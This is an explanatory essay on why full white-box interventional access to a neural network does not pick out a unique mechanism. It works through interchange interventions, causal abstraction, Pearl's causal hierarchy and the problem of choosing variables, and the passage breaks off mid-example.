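# Why full white-box interventional access to a neural network does not identify a unique mechanism

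## What does it mean to identify a mechanism inside a neural network?

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image or a numerical code for some words. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple fixed function. The last layer produces the output. The numbers computed in between are called activations, and the places that hold them are called neurons, or units. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, but nobody chooses what the activations should stand for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out, after training, what a network computes between input and output, and to explain it in terms a person can follow.

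Researchers can record all the activity in an artificial neural network during any task and alter it as precisely as they like, limited only by the cost of computing. Most sciences lack such access. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) begins by imagining scientists with the same access to a brain. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for decades that even these scientists would be far from understanding thought. To see what researchers can and cannot conclude from this access, we need a few terms from causal inference, the study of how to learn about causes from data and experiments.

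### The network as a causal model

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which X is a digit from 0 to 9 and Y is true exactly when X is greater than 5. A hard intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its rule and leaving the other rules unchanged. Setting X to 7 makes Y true, but setting Y to true does not change X, because the rule for X does not involve Y. A list of which values occur together would not show this difference.

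A quantity is identifiable if the stated evidence and assumptions determine it uniquely, apart from a stated set of differences that do not matter. Suppose a sealed device multiplies its input by *a* and then multiplies the result by *b*, and an input of 1 gives an output of 6. The product *ab* is identifiable, but the individual factors are not, because they could be 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or 12 and one half. All pairs whose product is 6 form an equivalence class, the set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. If we open the device and read the number between the two steps, we can determine *a* and therefore *b*.

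A feedforward network, in which signals run only from input to output, is already a causal model. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small one as three rules:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

Here X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two hidden layers, and Y is the output. The network is deterministic, so a given input always produces the same activations. Researchers in medicine or economics have to estimate rules like f₁, but here we can read them off the weights. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues grant at the outset, this means that, in an obvious sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network.

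This is white-box access, meaning access to a system's weights and activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) contrasts it with black-box access, where an outsider can only send queries and look at the outputs. With white-box access, researchers can do four things to any activation on any input:

- read it;
- ablate it, for instance by setting it to zero;
- overwrite it with any other number;
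- patch it, by copying in the value that the same unit takes on a different input.

All but the first are hard interventions. Patching, also called interchange intervention, gives part of a network, or a variable of an algorithm, the value it would have on a different input. Researchers rely on it heavily, partly because a patched value is always one that some real input produces, while an arbitrary number might push a unit into a state it never reaches in normal use.

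### The "what" and the "where"

A complete list of a network's weights accounts for every output but doesn't help a reader understand how the network works, so researchers want a shorter explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) splits a mechanistic explanation into *what* algorithm the network runs and *where* in the network it runs. In the paper's example, a vision network recognises rectangles. The algorithm might be "find edges, find right angles, check that there are four of them", and the location would specify which units perform each step. The explanation therefore consists of a high-level algorithm, which is a small causal model, and a mapping from activations to the algorithm's variables.

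Researchers look for a mechanism in two ways. One is to find a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections said to produce a behaviour, and then try to say what each piece does. Definitions differ on how much a circuit must achieve. Méloux and colleagues count any subgraph with a path from input to output as a circuit and then score its error, the share of inputs on which its output differs from that of the whole network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses the word only for a subset that can fully recreate the behaviour on its own.

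To decide which components belong in a circuit, researchers commonly patch them. They run the network on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one, copy a component's clean activation into the corrupted run, and see how much of the normal behaviour returns. Asiaee writes the recovery as

(patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

so that 0 means the patch restored nothing and 1 means it restored everything. A high score shows that the component matters. It does not show what the component does, a gap that Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe as the difference between causal relevance and causal role. Even the relevance can be hard to measure. When researchers ablate attention heads (components of a language model that move information between words), later components sometimes make up part of the loss,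 so the measured effect belongs partly to the head and partly to everything downstream of it.

The other way is to start with a hypothesis and then align it with the network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes three stages: writing down an algorithm that might explain the behaviour, searching for places in the network that could hold its variables, and testing each candidate with interchange interventions. For example, we might hypothesise that a network that adds three digits first adds *x* and *y*, stores the sum somewhere, and then adds *z*. To test a suspected location, we copy its contents from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3), which normally outputs 6. If the location holds the sum of the first two digits, the output should become 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

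### One interchange intervention by hand

The example that recurs throughout this literature is a psychology task used to test abstract reasoning in infants and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the same relation, matching or not matching, holds within each pair. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one.

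An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if not, and B₂ is defined the same way for the second pair. The answer is yes if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small network, with weights chosen by hand, that solves the task for inputs of 0 and 1. Its first hidden layer has four units:

- u₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and u₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁);
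- u₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and u₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

Write *p* for u₁ + u₂ and *q* for u₃ + u₄. The second hidden layer computes max(0, *p* − *q*), max(0, *q* − *p*), *p* and *q*, and the output layer combines these four numbers with weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99. (The last two weights have to be negative for the network to solve the task, as they are in the larger version by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues.) The output is therefore

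max(0, |*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*))

and an output of zero counts as yes.

The proposed alignment maps B₁ to the units u₁ and u₂, with B₁ = 1 when the two units have equal values, and maps B₂ to u₃ and u₄ in the same way. To test the claim about B₁, we use (0, 0, 0, 1) as the base input and (1, 0, 1, 1) as the source. We copy B₁ from the source run into the base run in the algorithm, and do the same with u₁ and u₂ in the network.

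| Run | u₁, u₂, u₃, u₄ | Network output | B₁, B₂ | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01 (no) | 1, 0 | no |
| Source (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 (no) | 0, 1 | no |
| Base, with the first pair patched | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 (yes) | 0, 0 | yes |

In both the network and the algorithm, the two ordinary runs output "no", but the run that mixes them outputs "yes". This makes it a decent test, because a network that merely carried the source's answer in u₁ and u₂ would have failed by outputting "no".

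Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. The 16 possible inputs give 256 combinations of base and source for testing B₁. Running them all is unnecessary because *p* and *q* can each only be 0 or 1 after any such patch, and the output formula is right in all four cases, so the IIA is 100%.

A worse alignment gives the same network a lower IIA. If B₁ is aligned with u₁ alone, a patch from a source beginning (0, 1) often fails to transfer the mismatch, because u₁ responds to a mismatch only when x₁ is the larger number. The patched network then agrees with the algorithm in 176 of the 256 combinations, or about 69%, even though the network answers every unpatched input correctly. IIA therefore measures a combination of network, algorithm and alignment.

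When every intervention on the algorithm and its matching intervention on the network have matching effects, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard write the condition as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L is the network, H the algorithm and *i* an intervention on the network. The map τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's states, and ω translates interventions. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same thing as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

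We made three simplifications to get from the network to the algorithm, and the weights did not determine any of them. We ignored some variables (the whole second hidden layer), treated several variables as one (u₁ and u₂ became B₁), and treated many values as one, since B₁ records only whether two numbers are equal. The last two are called coarse-graining. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that every alignment of this sort breaks down into these three kinds of simplification.

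### When the neurons are the wrong variables

Trained networks are rarely so tidy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difficulty with a network of two hidden units that computes "x₁ and x₂", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs true if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, and it gets all four inputs right. Patching contradicts the natural guess that h₁ holds the first input and h₂ the second. If that guess were correct, patching h₁ from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1) would switch the output to true. Instead, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94, so the sum is only 1.54 and the output stays false.

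But the weights only rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, so rotating the activations back recovers x₁ and x₂ exactly. If we swap the first of these coordinates and rotate forward again, the sum is 1.88, which counts as true. The algorithm is therefore present in the network, but it is spread across neurons.

A rotation like this is a change of variables, a one-to-one way of redescribing the same states. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls such a change an alignment map when it is applied to a network's activations before parts of them are matched to an algorithm's variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues find such rotations automatically by adjusting them step by step to increase the agreement between network and algorithm. They trained an ordinary network on the two-pairs task and found a rotation under which the algorithm with B₁ and B₂ reached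 100% IIA. Matching the variables to whole neurons had not worked.

The result is impressive but also slightly worrying, because the researchers chose the algorithm and let a search procedure choose the variables in which to look for it. They restricted the map to rotations. Sutter and colleagues prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map is unrestricted.

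*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines identifiability for a task that specifies which questions an explanation has to answer, which explanations are admissible, and how error is measured. The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest error, counting explanations as the same if they differ only in ways accepted in advance. Méloux and colleagues tested this in networks small enough to check every candidate. They found that several algorithms had perfect scores, as did several locations for the same algorithm.

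It is surprising that full access to a neural network does not identify a unique mechanism. When two causal accounts of a disease or a recession both fit the evidence, it is usually because researchers could not measure some variable or run some experiment. In a neural network, they know every weight and can perform every intervention, so the ambiguity needs another explanation.

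## What do interventions settle when the variables are fixed?

Researchers in causal inference usually start with an agreed list of variables and try to learn how those variables affect one another. For this problem, they know fairly exactly how much they can learn from observation, how much more they can learn from experiments, and what can remain unknown after every experiment.

### Three variables

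A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another if the first appears in the rule for the second. Take three variables X, Z and Y, each either 0 or 1, and three graphs:

- X → Z → Y;
- Y → Z → X;
- X ← Z → Y.

Suppose the starting variable in each graph is a fair coin, and every arrow copies a value but flips it 10% of the time. X and Z then agree 90% of the time, as do Z and Y, and the two kinds of error are independent. Each of the eight combinations of values therefore has the same frequency in all three graphs, so no amount of observation can tell the graphs apart. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses the two chains to show that observation does not determine causal effects.

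An intervention helps because setting a variable cuts the arrows into it and leaves the arrows out of it alone:

| Graph | Y = 1 after setting X to 1 | X = 1 after setting Z to 1 | Y = 1 after setting Z to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Z → Y | 82% | 50% | 90% |
| Y → Z → X | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| X ← Z → Y | 50% | 90% | 90% |

Setting X picks out the first graph but leaves the other two tied. Setting Z separates all three.

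Observation alone would have been enough to identify a fourth graph, X → Z ← Y, because X and Y are unrelated in it until we look only at cases with a particular value of Z. More generally, Verma and Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs are observationally equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and agree on every place where two unlinked variables both point to a third. *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2011) extended this rule to experiments.

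### How many experiments are enough?

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments it takes to find the whole graph among N variables. In each experiment, researchers randomise some variables and observe the rest. Randomising a variable amounts to repeating a hard intervention on it with values chosen at random. If researchers can randomise any number of variables at once, log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down, are sufficient and in the worst case necessary. If they can randomise only one variable at a time, they need up to N − 1. For 1,000 variables, the worst case is 10 experiments when they can randomise many variables at once and 999 when they can randomise only one.

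The saving comes from testing many pairs at once. Eight variables can be numbered in binary, from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second does the same for the second digit, and the third for the third. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises one of them and leaves the other free. If the randomised variable directly affects the free one, the two stay associated whatever else the researchers hold constant. If they don't stay associated, either there is no arrow between them or it points from the free variable to the randomised one. A fourth run with no intervention distinguishes these cases by showing which pairs are linked. Without this run, arrows into variable 111 would never show up, because the other three experiments all randomise it.

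The theorem assumes that there are no hidden common causes, that the way cases enter the sample does not distort the associations, and that no variable affects itself through a cycle. It also assumes perfect knowledge of which variables are independent in each experiment, and that these independencies reflect the graph. Eberhardt and colleagues describe their bounds as combinatorial rather than statistical, so the count of experiments leaves out how many patients or samples each one requires.

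The assumption about independencies can fail when two effects cancel. In *Direct Cause*, Eberhardt gives an example in which *a* affects *c* both directly and through *b*. Switching *a* on makes *c* more likely directly but less likely through *b*, so *c* occurs in 70% of cases whether *a* is on or off. An experiment that varies only *a* therefore shows no effect on *c*. Holding *b* at 1 reveals the direct effect, since *c* then occurs in 60% of cases with *a* on and 20% with *a* off.

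Hidden causes can make the causal structure even harder to identify. Eberhardt builds two models over three observed variables, *x*, *y* and *z*, and two hidden ones, *u* and *v*. In one model *x* directly affects *z*, and in the other it does not. The models match under passive observation and when researchers randomise any one or two of the observed variables, because averaging over *v* hides the direct effect. In the model with the direct effect, when *x*, *y* and *u* are all set to 1, *z* has probability 0.65 if *v* is 1 and 0.9 if *v* is 0. Since *v* is 1 in 40% of cases, the average is 0.8, the same as in the other model. A researcher who could also set *u* and *v* could tell the models apart.

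### When some experiments are off limits

Researchers can often intervene on only some variables. Hauser and Bühlmann group the graphs that such experiments cannot distinguish into interventional equivalence classes. Two graphs belong to the same class if they can produce exactly the same sets of distributions across all the available experiments. For observationally equivalent graphs, this holds exactly when deleting the arrows into the variables that each experiment sets leaves the same pairs linked in both graphs.

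In the three-variable example, suppose we can observe the system but can set only X. Setting X deletes the arrows into it, which leaves both Y → Z → X and X ← Z → Y with a single link between Y and Z. These two graphs form one class, and X → Z → Y is alone in another. The review *Causal Structure Learning* (2022) describes the usual way to draw a class, as a single graph in which a link has an arrow only if it points the same way in every member. The graph for the two-member class has an arrow from Z to X and a plain line between Y and Z.

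More interventions can only split the classes further, provided that for each variable, at least one experiment leaves it undisturbed. Without this condition, experiments can hide a link that plain observation would show. For example, researchers who only have data from setting X₁ can't distinguish a world where X₂ causes X₁ from one where the two are unconnected.

The ambiguity in all these cases is underdetermination by evidence. Several hypotheses about the same variables remain consistent with the evidence because nobody has run, or can run, the experiment that would distinguish them.

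### What would have happened to this patient?

Even a complete set of experiments can leave a question about an individual case open. Let X be a fair coin that decides whether a patient receives a treatment, and let Y be 1 if the patient recovers. A second, unobserved fair coin, U, stands for everything else about the patient. Two possible rules for recovery are Y = U and Y = X xor U, where "xor" gives 1 if its inputs differ.

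| | Y = U | Y = X xor U |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with treatment | 50% | 50% |
| Recovery without treatment | 50% | 50% |
| A treated patient who died, had they gone untreated | would have died | would have recovered |

Suppose a fair coin X decides whether a patient is treated, and a second, unobserved fair coin U helps determine whether the patient recovers (Y = 1) or dies (Y = 0). If a treated patient dies, the rule Y = U implies that U = 0 and the patient would have died without treatment too, whereas the rule Y = X xor U implies that U = 1 and the patient would have recovered without it. No randomised trial of X can distinguish the two rules, because both give the same distribution of outcomes under every setting of X. Setting Y doesn't help either, because X remains a fair coin under both rules.

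Bareinboim and colleagues use an equivalent pair of rules to separate the top two levels of computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-level hierarchy. The lowest level contains associations, the next contains the effects of interventions, and the highest contains counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a case that actually went differently.

The coins are typical: Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every causal model, the facts at one level leave facts at the next level undetermined. "Almost every" means that if a model were drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of drawing an exception would be zero. One exception is a model in which X is a coin flip and Y copies X. Interventions determine the counterfactuals there too, because no unobserved factor affects how Y responds to X.

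### A network with its neurons as the variables

If the variables are a trained network's input and the activation of every neuron, each of these doubts can be resolved, at least in principle.

A network has no hidden causes at this level, because researchers can read every input, weight and activation that enters a neuron's rule. If Eberhardt's *u* and *v* were neurons, researchers could hold both at 1, change *x*, and find the missing arrow. When a language model picks its next word at random, it does so in a final step, and researchers can record the random numbers or skip the step and look at the probabilities. Noise from small samples also disappears, because a single run gives a neuron's exact response to a given setting.

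Researchers can overwrite any set of neurons, so they can deal with effects that cancel out. When one attention head makes up for the loss of another, they can hold the second head at its original value and ablate the first again. The number of experiments hardly matters here, since the weights already give the whole causal graph.

Researchers can also answer counterfactual questions about a network by intervening on it. They couldn't do this for the patient because nobody could see U or treat the same person twice. In a network, U would be part of the recorded input, and researchers can run that input again with one activation changed and everything upstream unaltered. The new output is what the network would have produced if that activation had been different.

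Once we fix the neurons as the variables, we can identify the full causal model, including its graph, its rules, and every interventional and counterfactual quantity that follows from them. Bareinboim and colleagues point out more generally that anyone who knows the mechanisms can compute any causal fact. They suggest molecular biology and Newtonian physics as fields where knowing the mechanisms may be feasible, but a trained network is a much clearer case because its mechanisms are stored in a file.

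### Are counterfactual claims about models unverifiable?

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) seems to disagree. It applies Pearl's hierarchy to research on language models and concludes that counterfactual claims "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision".

Their running example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If researchers can predict refusal from a layer's activations, they have an association. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, they have an interventional result for the prompts they tested. The counterfactual question is what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which it wrongly complied.

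Another example from Joshi and colleagues shows the disagreement most clearly. A model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and outputs "Paris". They ask what it would have output if the activations at layer 5 had taken the values they have for "The Colosseum is in". They answer with Pearl's three steps: inferring whatever unrecorded factors explain the observed run, changing the activations, and computing the output with those factors held fixed. They argue that ordinary patching only changes the activations, because it lacks the structural model that the other steps need.

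This argument fails for neurons. Joshi and colleagues write each layer as a function of the layer before it, so once the input is recorded, no unrecorded factors remain to infer, and the network's code is the structural model they ask for. We can even answer the Eiffel Tower question without a new experiment if we replace the whole of layer 5, because every later layer and the output will then match the Colosseum run. Patching only part of the layer takes one extra run. That run uses the same prompt and weights, so it meets their definition of a counterfactual output, which is the output an intervention would have produced with all other external factors held fixed.

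The claim holds up much better for the variables that interest them most, which are representations that a learned map computes from the activations and concepts such as honesty or sentiment that researchers hope to find there. Suppose we ask whether the model would have refused if it had not taken the request to be harmless. We need an edit that changes only "harmless", so someone has to specify what must stay the same. Joshi and colleagues warn that a direction that steers behaviour may mix several concepts. Two edits might both remove "harmless", yet the model might refuse after one and comply after the other. We can compute both outcomes exactly and still not know which edit matches the question.

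The two positions therefore differ in what we have to hold fixed when we intervene. If the variables are neurons, we hold fixed the input, the weights and every neuron upstream of the edit, all of which are given with the network. Intervening on a concept requires holding the other concepts fixed, but no list of those concepts is given with the network.

To show that some components were necessary for an output, researchers must show that the output would have changed without them. If the components are neurons, researchers can test this with one run in which those neurons are set to zero. Setting them to their average values tests a different counterfactual, which also has a definite answer, so researchers should say which one they mean.

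Joshi and colleagues had language models grade 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, and about half could be read as claims at a higher level of the hierarchy than the method supported. The grading depended on conventions about what verbs like "encodes" imply, so the figure reflects loose wording more than false results.

### Averages, untried prompts and computing time

Some doubts about counterfactuals arise only because researchers average over prompts. Joshi and colleagues write the result of a patching experiment as a difference between two averages, which brings back the problem of the two coins. Let X be 1 if researchers replace a component and 0 if they leave it alone, and let U record which of two equally common kinds of prompt the model receives. Replacing the component never changes the output Y if Y = U, and always changes it if Y = X xor U. Under both rules, the average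 output is 50% with or without the replacement, but researchers can tell which rule holds if they keep the results for each prompt.

Claims about prompts that nobody has run are harder to settle. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-word prompts, so a claim about all of them has to rest on a sample or on a proof from the weights. A sample can mislead badly. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained networks on images of three coloured digits in which the hue of the ink was correlated with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind, but when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' outputs differed from labels based on shape in 26% of cases.

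Computing time sets another limit. Even if neurons could only be on or off, 300 of them would have about 10⁹⁰ joint settings. Choosing interventions well reduces the number needed. Khanzadeh and colleagues start from a set of candidate models, run an intervention for which the candidates predict different results, discard those that predicted wrongly, and repeat until no intervention within a set resource limit separates the rest. For the digit networks this took 13.6 interventions per image on average. In general, though, they show that deciding whether a separating intervention exists within the limit is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case, although a large enough computer would find the answer.

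When the procedure stops, it guarantees that the surviving candidates match the network on every intervention within the resource limit, but only if the initial candidates included a correct model. More computation can't remove this condition. In one test, networks bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, and guarantees about interventions on that unit could fail without warning. Twenty extra random interventions refuted 69% of these guarantees. The candidates were causal abstractions, which replace the network's neurons with variables such as the digit it detects, so the researchers had to choose those variables before any intervention could test them.

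## How can two causal accounts with different variables both fit every intervention?

Whether one variable directly affects another depends on which other variables are held fixed. Eberhardt starts from a definition by the philosopher James Woodward. Relative to a set of variables, *x* is a direct cause of *z* if some possible intervention on *x* would change *z* while further interventions hold every other variable in the set at some value. Suppose the set contains only *x* and *z*, and *x* is a direct cause of *z*. If we add a variable *y* that carries the whole effect, the graph becomes *x* → *y* → *z*. Holding *y* fixed now blocks the effect, so *x* is only an indirect cause of *z*.

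This kind of relativity is mild, because the longer list only adds detail and *x* affects *z* on both lists. Replacing variables rather than adding them can make an effect disappear.

### One activation with two different companions

Suppose a tiny network outputs the sum of two activations, y = h₁ + h₂. On some input, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 3, so y is 5. A researcher holds h₁ at 2, sets h₂ to 7, and gets y = 9. So h₂ is a direct cause of y relative to the variables h₁, h₂ and y.

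A colleague describes the same layer using h₂ and the sum u = h₁ + h₂. This loses no information, since h₁ = u − h₂. The colleague also sets h₂ to 7 but holds u, the other variable in this description, at 5. That forces h₁ to −2, and the output stays at 5. No change to h₂ moves the output while u is fixed, so relative to the variables u, h₂ and y, h₂ has no effect on y.

| Edit | h₁ | h₂ | u | y |
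|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Set h₂ to 7, holding h₁ | 2 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Set h₂ to 7, holding u | −2 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

The two researchers agree on every number in this table, and would agree on any row we added. The first describes the last row as an edit to both h₁ and h₂, while the second describes the middle row as an edit to both u and h₂. No experiment on the layer can show that either is wrong, yet one reports that h₂ affects the output and the other reports that it doesn't.

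The rotated "and" network described earlier stored each of its inputs across both units, so a researcher who insisted on whole units would have missed the algorithm it ran. In a network this small, it seems reasonable to prefer h₁ and h₂ because they are the real units and u is only calculated from them, but the rotated network shows that this reason isn't conclusive.

### What does it mean to change total cholesterol?

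Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give a medical example of the same problem. Researchers notice that high cholesterol goes with heart disease and recommend low-cholesterol diets. They don't know that cholesterol comes in two kinds, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. The example uses these invented probabilities:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
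|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Suppose a patient has low LDL and low HDL. If we raise total cholesterol to medium and hold HDL fixed, LDL has to rise, and the risk of heart disease doubles to 0.8. If we hold LDL fixed instead, HDL has to rise, and the risk falls to 0.1. Setting total cholesterol to medium therefore has no single effect on heart disease. A randomised trial wouldn't reveal this. It would produce one figure, and the researchers couldn't tell from the data that the figure depended on which drug or diet they used.

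Spirtes and Scheines then change the numbers so that the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, not on the mix of HDL and LDL. The risk is now 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 when the total is low, medium or high. Setting the total now has a definite effect on heart disease, but still not on another disease in the example, which has a probability of 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when HDL is low. Dong concludes in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that whether an intervention is well defined depends on which effect we are interested in. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021) argue in *Variable Definition and Independent Components* that it depends on the other variables in the set. Total cholesterol is well defined in a set with dairy consumption, which affects it through LDL, but ill-defined in a set with heart disease.

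The same trouble arises wherever quantities have a fixed sum. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) considers the hours a person spends each day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else. These always add up to 24, so a person who exercises more must spend less time on something else, and the effect on health may depend on whether that time comes from work or sleep.

Total cholesterol discards information, so researchers can remove the ambiguity by measuring HDL and LDL separately, which tells them exactly which change they made. But the pair u and h₂ discards nothing. Both researchers studying the network already know every activation in the layer, so no finer measurement could help them.

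Spirtes gives an example in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*. Let A and B be unconnected variables that are each 0 or 1, and let C be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If A and B both start at 0, we can set C to 1 by holding A fixed and changing B, or by holding B fixed and changing A. We can describe the system fully using either C and A or C and B, since each pair determines the remaining variable. A and B play symmetrical roles, so nothing about C favours either pair, and "set C to 1" doesn't specify a single action until we choose one.

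### One system, two vocabularies

The main result in Spirtes's paper concerns complete descriptions. Imagine two particles at rest on a line, with positions P₁ and P₂. Each position at one moment determines the same particle's position at the next, and neither particle affects the other. Now describe the particles with two new variables:

C = 2P₁ + P₂, D = P₁ + 2P₂

We can recover the positions from C and D, so anything we can say in one vocabulary we can translate into the other. The laws look the same as well. C stays at its old value, D stays at its old value, and neither affects the other. But the two vocabularies disagree about which actions are local:

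| Action | P₁ | P₂ | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Set P₁ to 0, leaving P₂ alone | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Set C to 4, leaving D alone | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Moving one particle changes both C and D, and changing C alone moves both particles. Having to combine the positions to get C and D doesn't make C and D less natural variables, because someone who started with C and D would have to combine them to get the positions.

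If the two positions vary independently across a population, with equal spread, they are uncorrelated, but C and D have a correlation of 0.8. Neither C nor D causes the other, and they have no hidden common cause. The positions are not a common cause, because C and D redescribe them at the same moment. C and D therefore violate the usual assumption that causally unconnected variables are uncorrelated. This could be a reason to reject C and D, but the assumption does not always single out one set of variables. If the positions also follow bell curves, then (P₁ + P₂)/√2 and (P₁ − P₂)/√2 are independent too, and so is every other rotation of the two. Spirtes notes that linear systems with bell-curve noise always have infinitely many sets of variables that satisfy the assumption.

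A better argument for the positions is that the particles are in different places. Changing C without changing D would require moving both particles at the same instant by matching amounts, which no mechanism could do reliably without a faster-than-light signal. Spirtes accepts this for particles but doubts that it matters for most causal research. A prediction about an intervention still applies if the intervention happens by accident, and variables such as inflation and gross domestic product don't occupy separate places. One drug might lower LDL, while another might lower total cholesterol without changing the difference between LDL and HDL, and it would be hard to say in advance which variable either drug acts on.

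The argument from location is even weaker for neural networks, because researchers can overwrite a whole layer at once. Changing two units by matching amounts is therefore about as easy as changing one.

### Can interventions or simplicity break the tie?

Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends Spirtes's result to linear models in general. (The title refers to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the colour words "grue" and "bleen". We can define them from "green" and "blue", or do the reverse.) A linear model has the form

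x = Bx + e

where x is a list of variables, B is a table of their direct effects on one another, and e is a list of noise terms. Let y = Tx be any reversible linear mixture of the variables. Multiplying both sides by T gives

y = (TBT⁻¹)y + Te

The translated system is also a linear model, with its own table of direct effects and its own noise. Its table has the same eigenvalues as the original table, and these determine whether effects die away or grow as they feed back through the system. So if the original system settles down, the translated one does too.

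*Green and grue causal variables* then asks how far the ability to intervene, or a preference for simpler systems, could help us choose a set of variables. It assumes that the system settles down after each intervention. This assumption makes identification easier, because we can compare settled states only if they exist. Even so, it is hard to see how interventions alone could identify the right variables. As with the particles, acting on x can produce every state that acting on y can. The full list of actions and results is the same under both descriptions, so it gives us no reason to reject either. Interventions could favour one set only if some actions were unavailable, or if we had a reason to treat certain actions as more basic than others.

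Simplicity looks more promising at first. It is no help with the particles, since both graphs have the same arrows. But Spirtes also gives an example in which A affects B:

A = e₁, B = 3A + e₂

Here e₁ and e₂ are independent noise terms. If we again define C as 2A + B and D as A + 2B, then once the system has settled, the equations become

C = D − (2e₁ + e₂), D = (4/3)C + (1/3)(e₁ + 2e₂)

One arrow has become a loop in which C and D affect each other, and the noise terms are now correlated. Most people would choose A and B as the variables. Spirtes has a practical reason to agree, because researchers had no method proven reliable for discovering graphs with both loops and correlated noise.

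If we apply the preference for simplicity consistently, though, we should also replace A and B. Let R = B − 3A. In terms of A and R, the system is A = e₁ and R = e₂, with independent noise and no causal relation between the variables. This is the simplest of the three descriptions. The effect of A on B is now part of the definition of B as 3A + R. Both descriptions correctly predict what would happen to B if we changed A, but only the one that uses A and B treats the change in B as a causal effect.

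### Two algorithms for the two-pairs task

Both problems appear together in an example that Geiger and colleagues build from the two-pairs task. Write XNOR for the opposite of XOR, so that it gives 1 if its two inputs are equal. The algorithm used earlier for this task, which they call M, then has these rules:

- B₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂);
- B₂ = XNOR(A₃, A₄);
- C = XNOR(B₁, B₂).

A second model, M*, has the same inputs and output but a different middle:

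- D₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂);
- D₂ = XNOR(XNOR(A₁, A₂), XNOR(A₃, A₄));
- C = D₂.

In M*, D₁ also records whether the first pair matches, but no later step uses it. D₂ computes the final answer directly from the four inputs, and C copies it.

On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the first pair matches and the second does not. M has B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0 and C = 0, and M* has D₁ = 1, D₂ = 0 and C = 0. B₁ and D₁ have the same rule and the same value on every input, but setting B₁ to 0 in M changes C to XNOR(0, 0), which is 1, while setting D₁ to 0 in M* leaves C at 0.

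This looks like a case where a single intervention refutes one of the models. It would be, if we had agreed in advance which part of a device B₁ and D₁ both stood for. We could then force that part to 0 and see whether the output changed. But M and M* can also describe the same device, because we can translate between their variables:

B₁ = D₁, B₂ = XNOR(D₁, D₂)

and in the other direction

D₁ = B₁, D₂ = XNOR(B₁, B₂)

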